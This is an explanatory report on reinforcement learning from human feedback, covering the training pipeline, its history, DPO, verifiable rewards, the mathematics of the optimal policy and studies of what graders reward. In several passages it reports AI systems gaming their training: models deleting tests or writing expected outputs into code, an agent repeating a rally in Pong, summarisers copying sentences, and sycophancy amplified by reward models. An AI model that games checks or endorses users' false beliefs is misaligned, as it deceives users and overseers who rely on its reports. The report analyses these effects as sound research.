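# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: what it changes in a language model's answers and abilities

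## What training on human judgements is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of what it does. With a language model, a program that writes text one short piece at a time, the method works roughly as follows. People read several answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns from those picks to score any answer. The language model is then trained further to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers began adopting RLHF for chat assistants in 2022. It is now considered a type of preference training, which includes any training on judgements of which answer is better.

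People who build language models disagree about how much preference training contributes. Some think a model learns nearly all its abilities beforehand, and that preference training only determines how it replies. Much of the disagreement depends on what information reaches the model during this training, so this report explains the mechanics first.

### From predicting text to answering questions

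A language model starts as a pretrained model, or base model, which developers train only to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text. That text usually contains 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who has built several open assistants.

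The pretraining objective makes no distinction between questions and other text, so the model continues a question the way similar text tends to continue. On the web, the next line may be an answer, the next item in a quiz, or a complaint about duplicate threads. Lambert gives a mild example in which two models continue the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Both name George W. Bush. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, then runs on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an openly documented assistant, answers in a full sentence, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops. This is one prompt picked for teaching, and Lambert adds that newer base models are more flexible because developers now mix more varied data into their training.

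*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, describes a mismatch between the objective of predicting the next token of a web page and the goal of doing what a user asks, helpfully and safely. The base model, GPT-3, could answer questions about code, but it needed careful prompting and did not usually follow a plain instruction to do so.

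The standard first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained to imitate example answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but each training text is a request followed by a good reply. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the example answers covered about 13,000 prompts. After this step, the model replies to questions as an assistant would. The later steps do not give it good answers to imitate word for word.

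Models are trained on human judgements as well as written examples because good examples are slow to write, and for some tasks nobody can write them. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, gives the core intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing the good one. Imitation also doesn't address the mistakes the model makes when it writes for itself, because the examples show only what a contractor would write.

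The next step is to collect judgements of the model's own answers. A grader (a person who judges answers for training) sees one prompt and several replies. In the InstructGPT project, graders ranked between four and nine replies at a time. Each ranking implies a winner for every possible pair, so it yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Other projects show graders two replies and a sliding scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers then commonly record only which reply won, discarding how strongly the grader preferred it.

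In these records, the winning reply is better only than the replies shown beside it, so a reply can win even when all of them are wrong. The judgement also depends on what the grader was looking for. Ouyang and colleagues had their graders put helpfulness first in the comparisons used for training, then truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The graders also had to guess what somebody else had wanted, since most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Any two graders agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

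In the third step, developers use the comparisons to train a reward model. They copy the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number, the reply's score. They then train this copy until the replies graders preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The gap between two scores gives an estimate of the probability that a grader would prefer one reply to the other, much as the gap between two chess ratings gives an estimate of the probability of a win.

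A reward model stands in for human graders because reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected at most 60,000 human labels per task, while the language model in training produced two million answers that needed a score. InstructGPT's reward models were imperfect substitutes, correctly predicting which of two answers a grader would prefer 72.4% of the time for graders whose judgements were used to train them and 69.6% of the time for other graders. The graders disagreed with one another about as often as the models were wrong.

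The last stage is the reinforcement learning loop. The language model, now called the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and an update shifts the policy's weights. Human labels play no direct part at this stage, and the 31,000 prompts OpenAI used for it had no human answers or rankings attached. The policy is compared with a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. The more probable an answer is under the policy than under the reference model, the more the training subtracts from its score. This deduction, the KL penalty, keeps the policy close to the kinds of answers for which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, graders judged only the style of a passage, and the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

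Developers can repeat the last two steps, with fresh comparisons on the improved policy's answers.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the prompt is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The policy writes four answers, and the reward model scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2 (the numbers are invented). The average score is 0.8, so the first answer is 1.2 above average, the second 0.2 above, the third 0.4 below and the fourth 1.0 below.

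For each token in the first answer, the update changes the weights slightly to make that token more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. The strength of this change is proportional to 1.2. The update does the same for the second answer, but much more weakly, and it makes every token in the third and fourth answers less probable. The policy then generates answers to new prompts and the procedure repeats, often for thousands of batches or more.

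Lambert's chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, from the same textbook, describes the variants. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many recent systems use, follows the example but also divides by the spread of the scores. It gives every token in an answer the same value. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, adds another network that estimates how well an answer is going at each token, so the push can differ between tokens. Both algorithms limit how far a single batch can move the policy.

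Some consequences follow from the arithmetic alone. If the first answer has a false date in its third sentence, then in the simple version the tokens of that date also get the push of 1.2. Over many samples such pushes tend to cancel, because a phrase that appears as often in poor answers as in good ones gets pushed both ways. But they don't cancel for an error that regularly accompanies something graders like. If all four answers get the same score, none of them gets a push, even if all four are excellent. An answer that the policy never writes gets no push of its own, however good it would have been.

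The policy never receives the reason for a judgement. A grader may have preferred the second reply because the first had the date wrong, but the record shows only which reply the grader preferred. The reward model has to infer a reason from thousands of such records, and it can infer the wrong one. The policy also never receives the correct answer. It gets a score for what it wrote, and if all its attempts were wrong, the least bad one becomes more likely.

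Training follows the reward even when the reward is wrong, as a bug in Ziegler and colleagues' project showed. They were training a model to continue stories in a cheerful tone when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural English while learning to produce whatever graders rated lowest. Because the instructions told graders to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished.

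### Where the method came from

Researchers trained simple agents on human ratings before they applied the method to language. They had done so since at least 2008, when a system called TAMER learned a reward from people who scored its actions. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to the larger neural networks of the time. They showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game, and asked which clip came closer to a goal described in a sentence or two. They trained one network to give higher scores to the behaviour people chose, and at the same time trained the agent to increase its score.

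In their best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour. It was unclear how to write a formula that would reward this movement. On eight standard robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons gave results close to those from training on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned a good deal on most games, but on Qbert the agent trained on human choices failed to get past the first level.

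The robot's controller began with random weights, so the backflip was a new ability that it learned from the comparisons. A language model has already been trained on trillions of tokens of text before preference training begins, so it is much less clear which of its later abilities are new.

The same paper also contains an early case of the score used in training diverging from the intended goal. In one variant, all the comparisons (made by a program standing in for the human) came from the beginning of training, before the agent could play. An agent trained that way on the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

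Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language two years later, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Training for tone and style took very little data. After 5,000 comparisons, graders preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's at least 86% of the time. When trained to summarise with 60,000 labels, the model became what the researchers called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, and skipped greetings and other preamble. The model had no built-in copying mechanism. Graders had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. This doesn't fully explain the result, because graders also preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. The researchers suspected that some graders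 checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy.

InstructGPT widened the range of tasks from summaries to almost anything a customer might type. Its three stages (example answers, reward model, reinforcement learning) became the template for chat assistants. According to Lambert, OpenAI hinted that the original ChatGPT used the same recipe. Open projects spent 2023 reproducing parts of the recipe.

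### Other ways to supply the judgement

By 2024 most open models had replaced the reinforcement learning loop with direct preference optimization, or DPO. It uses the same kind of data, pairs of answers with a winner and a loser, no matter who judged them, but needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers from the model being trained. It raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one, measured against the reference model. Lambert, a practitioner, estimates that DPO achieves 80% or more of what the full procedure does, at far lower cost.

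An AI grader is a language model that judges replies. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles once and a model rates its own outputs against them, so nobody has to label individual replies. AI graders are cheaper than human ones, but the trained model inherits their biases, according to *Training Pipeline*, a set of course notes from Calvin University. As with human graders, the policy is trained on judgements that can be mistaken or swayed by a well-worded reply.

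Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with a program. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with a known solution, and for a coding task it runs tests. The model is updated as described above, with "passed" or "failed" in place of the reward model's score. The reward therefore depends on correctness, though it provides only one bit per attempt, and a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward. Lambert describes such rewards as exact, with no proxy in between. That holds for a final number in arithmetic but less well for code, where the Calvin notes list models that delete the tests or write the expected outputs into the program. The method is also limited to what a program can check, which excludes qualities such as whether a letter of condolence has the right tone.

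The categories overlap in practice, because preference training can be done without human preferences. A developer can use a checker to build preference pairs, with a correct solution as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser, and then run DPO on them. Evidence that "preference training improved mathematics" may therefore come from such pairs, which carry information about correctness that ordinary graders' choices may lack.

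In recent open recipes, preference training is usually the middle stage. Tülu 3, released in late 2024, begins with supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, continues with DPO on about a million comparisons, and ends with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards on roughly 10,000 prompts. InstructGPT used roughly a tenth as many comparisons. Olmo 3, a fully open family from 2025, also includes DPO. Since DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that popularised verifiable rewards in 2025, a growing share of computing power has gone into the reinforcement learning stage. For Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, that stage took about 28 days on 224 processors. In March 2026 Lambert described human preferences as still in use but evolving slowly and no longer the industry's main focus, while new work went into agents that act over many steps.

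Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. The makers of the leading closed assistants don't disclose it, and Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. This limits what outsiders can conclude from an assistant's improvement over its base model. The improvement comes from the whole training pipeline, and measuring preference training's share requires comparing models that differ only in that stage.

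### What "better" can mean

Claims that preference training makes a model better run together at least five questions, and the answers can differ for the same model.

To test whether a model can solve a programming problem at all, one draws a hundred answers and checks whether at least one is correct. How often the model solves the problem is a separate measure, the chance that a single answer is correct. A rise from 1 correct answer in 100 to 60 in 100 would feel to a user like a new ability, even though the model could already solve the problem. The update described above directly changes how often the model succeeds, because it only moves probability between answers that the policy already writes.

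A third matter is whether judges prefer the model's answers. This is usually expressed as a win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which a judge picks one model over another. A win rate can rise with no change in correctness, for instance because the explanations become easier to read. A fourth is test scores, which come from fixed questions with known answers or from an automatic formula. Their usefulness depends on how well the test matches what people want.

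In the 2019 work on summarising news articles, plain supervised fine-tuning scored higher than preference training, by 31.1 to 28.7, on ROUGE, a standard formula that counts overlapping phrases between a summary and a human-written one. Graders, however, chose the preference-trained model's summaries over the supervised model's 80% of the time. When the researchers checked summaries of 30 articles, they found 29 accurate ones from the preference-trained model and 19 from the supervised one. The preference-trained model achieved this accuracy by copying, which is undesirable in a system meant to summarise in its own words.

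The fifth question is whether the model helps someone finish a task. Besides overall preference, Ouyang and colleagues asked graders whether each reply followed the instruction, respected any stated limits or made things up. But they acknowledged that a grader reading a stranger's prompt may misjudge what the stranger wanted. The graders were also contractors who didn't need the replies for tasks of their own, such as sending a letter or running a program, so finding out whether a reply was useful requires following the person who asked for it.

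## Theory: what the training objective can and cannot change

If training continued until no update could improve the objective, a short formula would give the final probability of every answer the starting model might write. Real training only approximates this result, and some of the differences affect whether a model can learn anything new.

### From choices to scores

Reward models usually turn the gap between two scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer y has a hidden score r and that graders choose as follows:

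P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Developers fit the reward model to the recorded choices by minimising the average of −log σ(r_w − r_l), where w marks the answer the grader chose and l the one the grader rejected.

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. These differences also add, so the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If graders choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will choose A over C 88% of the time, but a group of graders with different preferences may not fit that prediction.

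### Where the training would end

The reinforcement learning stage looks for the policy π that maximises

(average reward of the policy's answers) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence, so a small β lets the policy move far from the reference model for a modest gain in reward.

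Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the solution in a few lines. For one prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers:

Σ π(y|x) · [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The reward r equals β log exp(r/β), so it can go inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ] )

The values in the square brackets don't add up to 1, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total, Z(x), makes them one. With π* as the name for that distribution, the objective becomes

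β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy has no influence on the first term. The second is at its best when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when π and π* are identical. The optimum is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The ideal policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

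### Four answers to one question

Suppose the reference model answers some question in three ways. It gives a plain correct answer with probability 0.30, a polished but wrong one with probability 0.10 and an obviously wrong one with probability 0.60. A brilliant answer also exists, but the model never writes it. The reward model scores the plain answer 1, the polished one 2 and the obviously wrong one 0, because past graders tended to choose polish. (All the numbers are invented.)

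At β = 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by e, e² and 1, which gives 0.82, 0.74 and 0.60. Dividing by their sum, 2.15, gives the second row of the table.

| | Plain correct | Polished wrong | Obviously wrong | Brilliant | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0 | 1.06 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0 | 1.59 |
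| β = 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.95 | under 0.01 | 0 | 1.94 |

As optimisation gets stronger, the correct answer at first becomes more likely, mostly at the expense of the obviously wrong one. Once the obviously wrong answer has become much less likely, the correct answer starts to lose probability, mainly to the polished one. This reversal happens at a β of about 1.1, where the average reward reaches 1, the correct answer's own score. Slightly stronger optimisation makes an answer more likely only while its score is above the current average.

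The average reward, which developers can watch during training, rises in every row. The optimisation works perfectly throughout, and the harm comes entirely from the polished answer's score of 2. If the reward model had scored that answer 0, the correct one would have reached 0.76 at β = 0.5 and kept rising. A later section covers real training runs in which researchers have measured the same rise and fall.

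The penalty keeps the policy from putting all its probability on the top-scoring answer. At β = 1, always giving the polished answer would yield a reward of 2 minus a KL penalty of log 10, or 2.30, for a net of −0.30. That is worse than the untrained model's 0.50. The mixture in the table nets 0.77.

### The same optimum without a reward model

Direct preference optimization comes from reading the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

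r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. The probability that a grader prefers one answer to another then depends only on the policy and the reference model. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π* gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

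−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Minimising the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss over the data fits a reward model and finds that reward model's best policy in one step. The updates give the most weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones without this weighting, the model's summary of a Reddit post about dating just repeated the word "when".

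The value of β strongly affects how much the model must change to fit graders' preferences. If graders prefer one answer to another 73 to 27, fitting that preference with β = 0.1, the default in their experiments, requires the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's to grow about 20,000-fold from its value in the reference model. With β = 0.5, which they used for summaries, the ratio has to grow about sevenfold.

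The loss constrains only the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's. Training can therefore make both answers less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to answers that no grader compared.

### Best-of-N as a reweighting

Best-of-N involves no training. The developer draws N answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that this procedure also reweights the starting model's answers. If no two scores tie, the probability of keeping answer y is

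N · π_ref(y|x) · U(y)^(N−1)

where U(y) is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. This describes best-of-N exactly, whereas the exponential formula describes an ideal that training approaches.

In the four-answer example, the probabilities can be calculated directly, because the obviously wrong answer is chosen only if all N draws produce it, and the polished one is chosen whenever it is drawn. With N = 4, the correct answer has a probability of 0.53, the polished one 0.34 and the obviously wrong one 0.13. With N = 16, the correct answer has a probability of 0.19 and the polished one 0.81. The correct answer's probability again rises and then falls, and the brilliant one's stays at 0.

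The correct answer's probability peaks higher under best-of-N than under the KL penalty because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the polished answer's lead of a full point helps it no more than a lead of a hundredth would. Best-of-N is also weaker in that it can multiply an answer's probability by at most N.

### Which traits grow

Developers usually care about traits that many answers share, such as length, confidence or agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues derive what happens to any such trait at the ideal optimum. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so in their paper a larger β means stronger optimisation.) If g(y) measures the trait, then its average changes by

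Cov( g(y), exp(r(x,y)/β) ) / Z(x)

with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. A trait becomes more common exactly when, among the answers the model already gives, it goes together with a high exponentiated reward. Nobody has to intend this, and the trait need not be what graders were rewarding.

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the share of answers with the trait changes by p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z(x). Here p is the share of starting answers with the trait, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among them, and m₀ is the average among the rest. In the example above, where the trait is correctness, m₁ is 2.72 and m₀ is 1.91 at β = 1, so the share of correct answers rises. At β = 0.5, m₁ is 7.39 and m₀ is 8.66, so the share falls.

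Correct answers have the higher average score throughout, at 1 against 0.29 for wrong ones. Under weak optimisation, this difference makes correct answers more common, but under strong optimisation the exponential gives so much weight to the top scores that a small group of very high-scoring wrong answers can outweigh it. A developer who compares only average scores can therefore miss the problem.

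The factor p(1 − p) is zero when the starting model always or never shows a trait, so that trait can't change. If the starting model corrects a certain false belief in every answer, it will still do so at the ideal optimum, even if the reward model would score agreement higher.

### The case of agreement

Shapira and colleagues developed this theory to explain sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and data are unlimited, the reward learned from graders' comparisons has an average gap between agreeing and correcting answers equal to the average log-odds that graders prefer the agreeing one.

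Averaging log-odds gives rare, lopsided results a lot of weight. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, and the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model scores it below correction on average. How often graders choose agreement therefore doesn't determine whether the reward model favors it on average.

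The researchers tested how often the reward favours agreement by adapting questions from factual benchmarks. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored all the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of prompts, so the reward favoured correction on most of them. The share was similar for the smallest and largest reward models.

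Next they sorted the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreeing with the user, and applied best-of-N to a different model's answers. As N grew, the selected answers endorsed the user's error more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. In a separate comparison, a model trained with PPO endorsed users' errors more often than the fine-tuned model it started from.

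The best-of-N result supports the direction of the theory, but it is a fairly weak test because the same reward model was used to measure the lean towards agreement and to pick the answers. The estimate of 30 to 40% is less certain. The two instructions produced answers that differed in tone as well as in agreement, and the researchers didn't control for length or warmth, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style. One of the three randomly drawn prompts they show also contains no factual error, since the user just asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

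They also derive a remedy. During training, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief, just large enough to keep such answers at their original frequency. The resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced among all policies that meet this condition. In the example at β = 0.5, a penalty of 1.43 keeps the polished wrong answer's probability at 0.10, while the obviously wrong answer falls to 0.19 and the correct one rises to 0.71. The calculation assumes that the developer can reliably detect the bad answers, which is the hard part, and the researchers did not train a model this way.

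They also conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake. Explaining why graders favour agreement requires studying the graders.

### The limit set by the starting model

At the optimum of the training objective, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by some factor, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. This is the main mathematical argument for the view that preference training adds no abilities. Rafailov and colleagues describe the task as selecting the desired behaviour from the model's very wide knowledge and abilities.

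The strict limit hardly ever applies, because a language model's last layer gives every token a probability above zero. The proof that DPO can represent any Bradley-Terry reward also assumes that the reference model gives every answer a positive probability. The practical question is what happens to extremely rare answers.

Suppose the brilliant answer has a probability of one in a million and a score of 4. The developer trains to the optimum at β = 1, makes the result the new reference model and repeats with the same reward model. Each round multiplies an answer's relative probability by the exponential of its score, so k rounds have the same effect as one round at β = 1/k. After four rounds, the polished wrong answer has 92% of the probability and the brilliant one has less than 3%. The brilliant answer has 62% after six rounds and 92% after seven. Best-of-N sampling from the original model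 would need about 700,000 draws for an even chance of producing the brilliant answer at least once.

The formula therefore allows a very rare answer to become the usual one. But it adjusts every possible answer at once, while real training adjusts only the answers the policy generates. At one in a million, the brilliant answer will probably not come up in the first round.

Generalisation can remove this obstacle. The derivation treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update on one changes its answers to others. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time, the probability of getting the whole solution right is about one in a million. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model gets the whole solution right 36% of the time, even if it never produced that solution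 during training.

Whether training can teach a model to give a rare answer depends on how rare the answer is and on whether it consists of parts that the model can practise elsewhere and that the reward model scores correctly. For example, a model is extremely unlikely to produce a particular ten-digit phone number that appeared nowhere in its pretraining text, and practice on other phone numbers doesn't make it more likely to.

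New comparisons can also add information. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of RLHF that collects new comparisons of the current policy's answers in each round. By the later rounds, graders are judging answers that the starting model would almost never have written. If a grader recognises one of them as better than any earlier answer, that judgement is information the original data did not contain.

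These arguments show that the formula doesn't rule out new abilities, but not that such abilities are common. Researchers study how common they are by drawing many answers from models before and after training. The formula is also reliable only when its assumptions hold. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) cautions that many theoretical guarantees in the field depend on idealised conditions that large applications may not meet. It adds that practitioners often choose methods with weaker theoretical support, such as PPO, because these work better.

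### Why sampling may help without new judgements

When all the human comparisons come before the reinforcement learning stage, the answers that the policy writes during that stage should add no new information about the graders. The reward model is built from those comparisons, so it can't contain more information about the graders than they do. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that training through a reward model ends at the same policy as training directly on the comparisons, if the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of scoring rules and optimisation is perfect.

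Their experiments gave a different result. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts, and used DPO for both methods so that the choice of algorithm could not explain any difference. The offline version trained on the original human comparisons. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to those same comparisons, drew 25 summaries per post from the policy, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new pair. The online version won more often when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the summaries. An online round also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human data. The gain remained when the researchers measured the training objective itself instead of using GPT-4o as the judge.

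They then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make the optimisation easier. An online round still improved the offline policy when all the training answers came from one model, which counts against the idea that the reward model's advantage comes from learning on a wider mix of answers. Weaker control over distance from the reference model may contribute, but both versions used the same penalty on that distance.

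The favoured explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule for judging from limited data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are best under some simple rule. Offline training searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but are best only under a complicated rule. This explanation is supported by the finding that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one of the same size, while one much larger than the policy did no better than the same-sized one. Lambert argues for collecting comparisons from people on the same grounds.

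Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found the least evidence against this explanation, and their experiments cover one task, where judging is plausibly easy. The result still weakens the argument that a model can't improve without new information, because the comparisons already contained enough information to identify a better policy than offline training had found. If the explanation is right, sampling helps a model make use of graders' comparisons but can't correct the graders' mistakes. If graders favour polished errors, a simple rule that captures their choices will also favour those errors.

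### One score for graders who disagree

The derivations so far assume that a single score lies behind every choice. Swamy and colleagues note that this assumption isn't reasonable when developers pool many people's choices, as they must at scale. A 60 to 40 split could mean that every grader leans slightly towards the first answer, or that 60% of graders firmly want the first and 40% firmly want the second. If the data don't record who made each choice, the reward model learns the same score gap of 0.41 in both cases.

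With more than two answers, pooling graders' comparisons can reverse a majority preference. Suppose 60% of graders are experts who rank a terse answer first, a worked explanation second and a vague answer last. The other 40% are beginners who rank the explanation first, the vague answer second and the terse one last. If graders compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.55 for the explanation, 1.24 for the terse answer and 0 for the vague one. The reward model would predict that graders choose the explanation over the terse answer 58% of the time, but only 40% do.

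This happens because the fit ranks answers by their overall share of wins. The explanation wins 70% of its comparisons, since everybody prefers it to the vague answer, and the terse one wins 60%. That outcome is defensible, because nobody ranks the explanation last. But it depends on which other answers the developer included. If the vague answer had been left out of the data, the terse one would have scored higher than the explanation.

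The formula for the optimum then raises the odds of whichever answer has the higher reward. At β = 0.1, the explanation's lead of 0.31 multiplies its odds against the terse answer by about 22, for experts and beginners alike, unless the prompt indicates who is asking.

Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects graders' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as a grader's expertise. They conclude that hidden context can cause preference training to produce strange or undesirable results, and connect it with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Developers can use a wide range as a sign that graders may be judging by different standards, and can then train the policy to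 avoid answers that some graders would rate very badly.

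## Studies of the graders: what people reward when they compare answers

Graders record which answer they prefer but not why, so researchers have to infer what graders reward from patterns across thousands of choices. Researchers usually describe each answer by a list of traits and estimate how much each trait raises an answer's chance of being chosen. Some instead alter one trait and measure how people's ratings change.

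### How to audit a preference dataset

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, audited HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowd workers' comparisons from Anthropic. They drew 15,000 pairs of replies at random from the part that concerns helpfulness. GPT-4 then compared the two replies in each pair on 23 traits, such as how truthful, assertive or empathetic they were. Trait i got a value φᵢ of +1 if the first reply had more of it, −1 if the second did and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted

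P(first reply preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with each reply's score a weighted sum of named traits. The weight αᵢ estimates how much trait i adds to the score when the other 22 traits are equal. The fitting procedure pulls every weight towards zero, so a trait gets a large weight only if many comparisons support it.

No single trait moved the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a weight of 0.24. But the weights add up, so a reply with three advantages of that size would win 67% of the time.

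Graders were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, and also replies that were more truthful. Matching the user was consistently among the most predictive traits when the researchers varied the analysis, though not always the most predictive. The figure for matching combines two labels, for the user's stated and implied views, because the regression could not reliably separate their effects.

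A model using the 23 labels correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. A short list of readable traits therefore predicts people's choices almost as well as a large network does, though the network may use different rules.

Such a regression controls only for the traits on its list. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, illustrate the problem with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume the reason was small classes, not that Brown comes first in the alphabet, but a standard preference model lacks the common sense to rule out the alphabetical explanation. Their method has a language model suggest reasons for choosing either option, condenses them into a few named dimensions and finds each dimension in the preference model's numerical representation.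 *What's In My Human Feedback?* by Movva and colleagues (2025) instead labels features in datasets that already contain human judgements.

For chatbot answers, 15 named dimensions captured only about 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 14 to 17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. Some of the remaining variation may not matter to graders, but a readable list leaves out most of the ways two chatbot answers differ. Wojtowicz and colleagues also ran experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. The named dimensions improved predictions of choices that had not been used to fit the model, and letting people correct the model's plain-language guesses about them improved predictions further. Neither experiment used chatbot answers.

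### How often graders agree

InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted which answer new graders preferred in 69.6% of comparisons. Two graders agree with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, so whether 69.6% is a poor result depends on how well any model could do given that much disagreement.

InstructGPT's reward model scored between 3 and 14 percentage points below the best possible score, depending on how graders' disagreements were distributed across pairs. If a share m of graders prefers the more popular reply in a pair, two random graders agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². A perfect reward model always predicts the more popular reply, so it matches a random grader with probability m. If every pair is equally contested, 73% agreement means that m is 0.84, so the perfect model would be right 84% of the time. But graders would also agree 73% of the time if they were unanimous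 on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the perfect model would then be right only 73% of the time. Every other pattern gives a maximum accuracy between these two.

Even a reward model that predicted graders' choices as accurately as possible would reproduce the mistakes most graders share. Agreement rates between graders don't reveal these mistakes, because graders who make the same mistake agree with each other.

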